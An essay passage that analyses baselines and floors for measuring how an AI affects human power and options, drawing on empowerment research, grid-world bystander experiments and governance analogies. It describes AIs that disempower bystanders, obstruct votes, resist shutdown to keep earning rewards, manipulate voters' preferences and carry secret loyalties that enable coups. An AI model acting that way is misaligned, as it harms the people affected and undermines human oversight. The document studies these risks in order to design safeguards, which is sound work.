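Instead of maximizing human power, an AI could pursue other tasks as long as that power stays above a floor. Once people have enough power, the AI has no further reason to rearrange their lives. Choosing the floor is still a choice of baseline, and in the running example it determines how much the AI interferes.

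| Floor | Options required | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 bits | 4 | Nothing, and it could close four of the eight options that would remain without it |
| 3.00 bits | 8 | Nothing, as long as it closes no options without opening others |
| 3.17 bits | 9 | Prevent the drought, for example |
| 3.32 bits | 10 | Prevent the drought and reorganize the economy, or stop the vote |
| 3.58 bits | 12 | Prevent the drought, reorganize the economy and stop the vote |

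Heitzig and Potham mention two such constraints, that long-term power must never decrease and that it must never fall below its starting value. The second applies a present-state baseline to a total. The first makes every gain a new minimum, so after a temporary boom the AI would have to keep power at the boom's level permanently. They warn that either constraint might be infeasible. If the AI can't prevent the drought and has no authority over the vote, power ends below its starting level of 3.32 bits whatever it does, at 3.17 if it reorganizes the economy and 3.00 if it does nothing. Every action breaks the rule, so the AI can't use the rule to choose between them. Designers would need a fallback, such as limiting the loss as far as possible, which means maximizing power until it recovers.

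In an appendix, they offer a version that adjusts to events. An action is permissible if

expected value of −2^(−L(s′)) ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γᵣ)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping aggregate power at today's level indefinitely. The AI could serve whoever it works for, as long as it expected the value of people's long-run power to be at least that high. This rules out a decline that the AI foresees, but if power declines unexpectedly, the next test starts from the lower level, as with the moving baseline. Distant losses also count for less. With γᵣ at 0.99, power 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of power now.

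Regulators would need a way to check whether any floor on human power is being met. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using logs of people's interactions with a deployed system to compare how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would achieve them by chance. A shrinking gap would be a useful warning, but the measure would cover only goals that people still pursue through the system. It would miss an option that everyone had given up on.

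### Swapping one option for another

Both worlds with ten options in the running example have 3.32 bits of empowerment, although four of the original options are gone. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this weakness with the sushi dish on a conveyor belt. If an agent replaced the sushi with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty for reducing empowerment would not apply even though the sushi was lost.

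Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals alike because one of its axioms lets individual power depend only on how attainable the goals are. This keeps the designers' tastes out of the measure, but it also means the AI could close option 6, the power to decide by vote, if it opened something else. They suggest that an AI could weight goals by how likely people are to hold them, but it would then have to learn what people want, which the measure was meant to avoid.

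In books such as *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a different kind of floor, arguing that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's political environment. A capability is something a person is able to do or be, even if they choose not to. Someone who is fasting, for example, has the capability to eat, which a starving person lacks.

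Nussbaum does not let a surplus in one capability make up for a shortfall in another, so her view is close to strong sustainability. An AI following her approach could not trade away people's political control for any number of new careers. The thresholds also apply to each person, so the AI could not offset one person's loss with gains for others. The thresholds protect abilities but leave people free not to use them, so a monk could take a vow of poverty as long as he could still leave the monastery.

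Someone has to decide which capabilities go on the list. Amartya Sen, the economist who began the capability approach, declined to endorse a fixed list and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Heitzig and Potham draw on Sen, and they prefer to count goals partly because a list is difficult to compile. Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each society, which is sensible for a constitution but gives an AI no number to use. She also accepts that a poor country may be unable to meet every threshold at once and calls the choice between them tragic, but an AI in that position would still have to make it.

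Setting a separate threshold for each of a few options seems safer than setting a floor on humanity's total options, because an AI should never be able to trade away the options people most need to correct its mistakes, such as voting and switching it off. A total measured in bits could still give a rough warning of losses that nobody thought to list.

### When helping one person disempowers another

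Early experiments on assistants meant to empower people mostly involved one assistant and one person. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment from how much the outcomes of random actions varied, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a system to approximate it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

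The researchers generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The researchers then measured how much influence the bystander's actions had, compared with a world in which the assistant acted at random.

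| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost power: empowerment assistant | Bystander lost power: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since it already expected random movement. In this respect, maximizing empowerment was much safer than inferring the user's goal.

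The definition counts any decrease, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%, so the 96% result is much stronger evidence than the figures near 50%.

The results also depend on a baseline. Power can be measured without one, but saying that an AI took power away requires a comparison. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not have counted if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

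Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers point out that nobody knows how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and that the method may not be realistic with many bystanders because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

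A company selling AI assistants would have little reason to accept that drawback for the sake of people who aren't its customers. A floor for bystanders might be easier to require than equal weights, since the assistant could serve its user freely until someone else's power came close to the floor. But millions of assistants could each stay within their own limits and together push a bystander below the floor, so someone would have to measure their combined effect.

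## Combining baselines and deciding who may reset them

No single baseline avoids both entrenchment and drift. Designers could use several at once, hoping each makes up for the others' faults, but the outcome depends on how they combine them. The table shows which options count as lost at a check in year 50, after the AI has prevented the drought and reorganized the economy.

| Option | Present-state baseline | No-AI baseline | Moving baseline |
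|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the vote closed them) | Lost | Not lost | Not lost |
| 3 (the AI saved it) | Not lost | Not lost | Not lost |
| 4 and 5 (the AI closed them) | Lost | Lost | Not lost |
| Loss-only measure | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The moving baseline gives 0 because options 4 and 5 counted only once, in the year the AI closed them.

### Strict, lenient and average rules

The strictest rule counts an option as lost if it is lost under any baseline. The loss is then 4, and the AI has the same reason to stop the vote as it does under the present-state baseline alone. Adding more baselines can only make this rule stricter. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same problem with their ParetoUD test, which an AI can often pass only by doing nothing. They suggest that in such cases designers should ask whether to build the AI at all. That may be good advice about a single product, but almost every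 large reform of a society closes off some options.

The most lenient rule requires the AI to pass the test against only one baseline. The measured loss is then 0, because every loss eventually disappears when measured against the moving baseline. An AI could close almost any option and still pass the next check. Its developers would also have a reason to keep proposing new baselines until the AI passed against one of them.

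Taking the majority of the three baselines gives a loss of 2, which counts options 4 and 5 but not the vote. That looks right, but the same rule would miss the loss of option 12 if it opened in year 20 and the AI closed it in year 40. Only the moving baseline would count that loss, since option 12 was neither on the switch-on record nor part of the world without the AI. Averaging the three results also gives 2, but stopping the vote would lower the average to 1.33, so the AI would still have some reason to stop it.

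Designers could instead give each baseline its own domain, such as the present-state baseline for political rights, the no-AI baseline for the economy and the moving baseline for everyday services. People would then argue about the boundaries. Flooding the valley could be classed as political or economic, and options 1 and 2 count as lost only if it is political. A company could call each handover in the food supply an everyday service, although together the handovers decide whether people can feed themselves without an AI.

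Boundaries can also become outdated. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were an afterthought. Those other bodies contain far more resources than the Moon, and it is still unclear which private uses of them would violate the treaty.

### A hybrid rule

A more promising approach gives each baseline a different job within one rule.

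The combined baseline starts with a short list of critical options that the AI must keep open, whoever or whatever threatens them. In the running example, the list contains only option 6, deciding such questions by vote. The list is a fixed minimum, so no forecast can excuse the loss of an option on it, and no ordinary vote can remove one. This gives the AI a reason to obstruct even a popular plan to abolish elections. The entrenchment is deliberate, and it is why the list has to be short.

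People have to write the list themselves. Commenting on a 2020 post that Krakovna published as Vika, Koen Holtman doubted that a general measure of lost options could reflect how differently people value humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna replied that she would like to build in as little knowledge of what people value as possible, but agreed that designers were unlikely to manage without any.

Next, add a record of the other options that are open, and an estimate of what would have happened to them without the AI. For each option on the record,

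charge = max(0, chance it would be open without the AI − chance it is open now)

The estimate excludes losses that the AI did not cause, so the AI is not penalized for the loss of a trade that would have died out anyway.

Finally, people should be able to reset the record, but only by ratifying a change through a process that shows the signs of legitimacy. The record then drops the options that the change closes and adds any that it opens. The estimate of what the world would be like without the AI restarts from the day the change is ratified.

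The reset corrects a fault in the estimate. With the estimate alone, the AI's penalty would increase if a vote passed that forecasters had expected to fail, so the AI would have a reason to stop it. Under the hybrid rule, a valid vote removes both options from the record, so the penalty is zero even if the result is a surprise.

| Option | Charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | People ratified its closure |
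| 2 | 0 | The same vote closed it. Even if the proposal had not mentioned option 2, the estimate would excuse the AI, because the vote would have passed without it |
| 3 | 0 | It is still open, though the AI gets no credit for saving it |
| 4 | 1 | It would be open without the AI, and nobody ratified its closure |
| 5 | 1 | The same, unless people later ratify the reorganization |

The total is 2, as under the no-AI baseline, but the hybrid rule changes what the AI has a reason to do next.

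| What the AI does | Charge before people ratify the reorganization | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reorganization in place | 2 | 0 |
| Reverses it | 0 | 3 |

Until people approve the reorganization, the AI has a reason to undo it. Once they approve it, options 12 to 14 are on the record and the AI has a reason to protect them. The early years work as a trial period only if the vote comes soon. If people still haven't voted after twenty years, the AI will still have a reason to attempt a reversal, even though it would wreck the lives people had built around the new options. Naiff and Goel describe this danger for any agent that has already made large changes when the no-AI baseline begins to guide it. Under that baseline, the agent should reverse as much as possible, whatever harm this does. Regulators who bring an existing AI under the rule should therefore begin with a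 newly ratified record.

The rule has other gaps. Until the next reset, the AI could drain the reservoirs without penalty, because the drought would have closed option 3 anyway. Under the estimate, the AI also avoids a penalty if a competitor would have closed options 4 and 5, or if the AI lied to voters who would have voted the same way regardless. Designers could penalize the AI whenever it was an actual cause of the loss, but they would then need a causal model that everyone accepted.

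### From task reward to ratification

The reset adapts a proposal in Krakovna's 2020 post. Her agent begins with the no-AI baseline, which restarts from the current world each time the agent earns a reward for its task. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off the belt. The baseline then becomes what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. The vase would stay intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. The baseline does not restart between rewards, so an agent that opens a door on its way to the store, before earning its reward, still has a reason to close it.

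The proposal requires rewards to be rare. If the agent received a small reward for progress at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the moving baseline. Krakovna adds a forecast at each reset. Otherwise, an agent could do something that causes damage later and collect its reward before the damage appeared. The new baseline would then include the damage.

Her main suggestion was to keep the no-AI baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore the work's side effects. An agent that is still earning rewards also has a reason to resist shutdown. Their last objection is that many tasks have no clear finish, which is also a problem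 for resetting the baseline. The task of running an economy never ends, for example, so people would have to decide when to reset.

Ratification would have to replace the reward as the sign that people accept a result. In a simulation, a fixed program gives the reward when the vase leaves the belt, and the agent cannot change that rule, but an AI that can talk to voters might persuade them to ratify a result too early. A reward also resets the whole baseline at once. If the agent broke a window while saving the vase, the broken window would become part of the new baseline, and the agent would have no further reason to repair it. A ratified proposal should therefore name the options it closes, and only those should be removed from the record. For agents with a clear goal, Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that designers use a causal model to identify the effects that follow from reaching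 the goal, protect those effects, and let the agent undo the rest.

After a reset, "without the AI" means that the AI has done nothing since that day. If the AI was already running the food supply, people might starve in the reference world, so the estimate fails in the same way as the moving baseline. In that case, the comparison should be with a policy that experts know to be safe, though Lindner and colleagues say such a policy can take a long time to design and is not always feasible. For the food supply, it might be a gradual handover to people who have kept the necessary skills. Keeping those skills would be a good candidate for the critical list.

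### Tolerating several references

People may never agree on one reference, and estimates of the world without the AI will often be wrong. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues use several references instead. They call these "safe shifts", meaning ways a person's preferences could develop that seem unlikely to be harmful, and measure how far a recommender moves people away from them. They tried two: preferences that stay as they were at the start, and natural preference shifts. Using only the first would encourage a recommender to stop people's tastes from changing. They trained the recommender on both, with equal weight on engagement, and describe this as hedging their bets.

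Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure as a reason for people to investigate, without claiming that every such shift is bad. The same approach could work for options. Options 4 and 5 are lost under both the switch-on record and the no-AI estimate, so the AI can treat them as lost without asking. Options 1 and 2 are lost under only one of these, so the AI would ask people whether the vote was valid. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a sign that it needs feedback from its designers. The difficulty is the number of questions, since people could review only a small share of a powerful AI's decisions.

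The recommender experiments also show how an estimated reference can mislead. When the researchers had to estimate the simulated users' preferences with a learned model, they measured the unrestricted recommender's distance from natural preference shifts as 3.53 instead of 8.58, and the penalized recommender's as 1.54 instead of 0.71. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but they understated the unrestricted recommender's influence by more than half.

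Regulators can allow for such errors by biasing the estimate against whoever benefits from it. UNFCCC's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* describes a standard that does this for projects selling carbon credits. A baseline might start 10% below "business as usual" (the emissions expected without the project) and must fall by at least another 1% over time. If a developer forecast 1,000 tonnes and the project emitted 500, the initial cut would reduce its credits from 500 to 400. The cut would cover small errors, but not overstatements as large as those researchers found in forest projects.

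Suppose an AI company estimates that options 4 and 5 each had a 40% chance of surviving without its product, while independent auditors put the chance between 70% and 90%. A regulator who used 90% would raise the charge from 0.8 to 1.8. But raising the estimated chance of survival by a large amount can cause entrenchment. If people are gradually leaving a religion of their own accord, no vote will ever ratify its disappearance. If the regulator assumed the religion would have survived without the AI, the AI would have a reason to keep people in it.

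### Who sets and checks the baseline

Whoever estimates what would have happened without the AI can excuse almost any loss, so the same body should not also write the critical list or audit the results. The UN carbon market separates some of these jobs. According to UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, an expert panel drafted the baseline standard and sought public comments, while a separate Supervisory Body makes recommendations to the countries in the Paris Agreement. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025) objected that the draft did not fully reflect rules those countries had already agreed on, including one on raising ambition over time. Outsiders could object because they could read the draft before its adoption.

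A company or government that builds a very powerful AI might give all these jobs to one body. MacAskill thinks the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's constitution. Board members could then decide for everyone else what counts as a loss. MacAskill would prefer several countries to run the project together, or one country with power spread widely within it.

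Under the hybrid rule, a legislature could write the critical list and an independent statistical office could make the estimates. Auditors should keep the original switch-on record even after people replace it as the baseline, and publish a comparison with it before every vote on a reset. Voters who had approved small losses year after year would then know the total when deciding whether to approve another.

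### Expiry dates

Under MacAskill's proposal for "explicitly temporary commitments", a major new law could lapse after a set number of years, or after computers had done a set amount of computation. A computation limit would suit a period in which AI produced decades of change within a few years, but companies could bring the deadline forward by using more computers.

MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and those came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Similarly, a company or country that would reject a permanent critical list might accept a ten-year one.

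Madison's warning about deadlines applies here too. If approval of the reorganization lapsed after twenty years, options 4 and 5 would return to the record, and the AI would have a reason to dismantle the economy people relied on. If the critical list lapsed, elections would lose their protection. Regular reviews like New York's would be safer because the old terms would stay in force until people agreed on new ones.

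Climate agreements already use regular revision. Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each country submits a new climate plan every five years, and each plan must go further than the last. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2021) notes that whether the agreement can achieve its objective depends on whether this ratchet mechanism works. Climate targets can move in one direction because the countries agree on the aim. A critical list must be able to both grow and shrink, because it would eventually block most reforms if it could only grow and protect nothing if it could only shrink.

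### How resets can go wrong

People may approve a change because the AI has made them want it. In their paper on changing values, Carroll and colleagues warn that even regularly relearning what someone wants may not undo an AI's influence. In their example, once an AI has led a user named Bob to believe conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them at every update. Similarly, voters who have depended on an AI's briefings for thirty years might approve whatever it has led them to want. After each reset, the options already lost would no longer count as losses. Designers could forbid the AI to campaign on its own resets and require a second vote after an election, though the second vote adds little protection if the same AI is still advising the voters.

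A small group could also take over the power to reset. According to research on AI-enabled coups that MacAskill cites, AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A leader with such an AI could ratify each seizure of power as it happened, and the AI would then defend the result. Requiring several bodies to agree makes this harder, but it also blocks some good changes. If two bodies each independently approve 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, requiring both to agree lets through 64% of good changes and 9% of bad ones.

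| Bodies that must agree | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 51% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

Real bodies would not be independent, especially if they all took advice from the same AI, so more bad changes would probably pass than the table shows.

During a deadlock, the old record stays in force even as the world changes. It doesn't protect new options, and it still gives the AI a reason to undo changes that people have come to rely on but have not ratified. Designers could tell the AI to make no irreversible changes, including reversals of its own earlier work, until the deadlock ends. That would limit the damage, but it would give anyone who preferred the existing arrangements a reason to prolong the deadlock.
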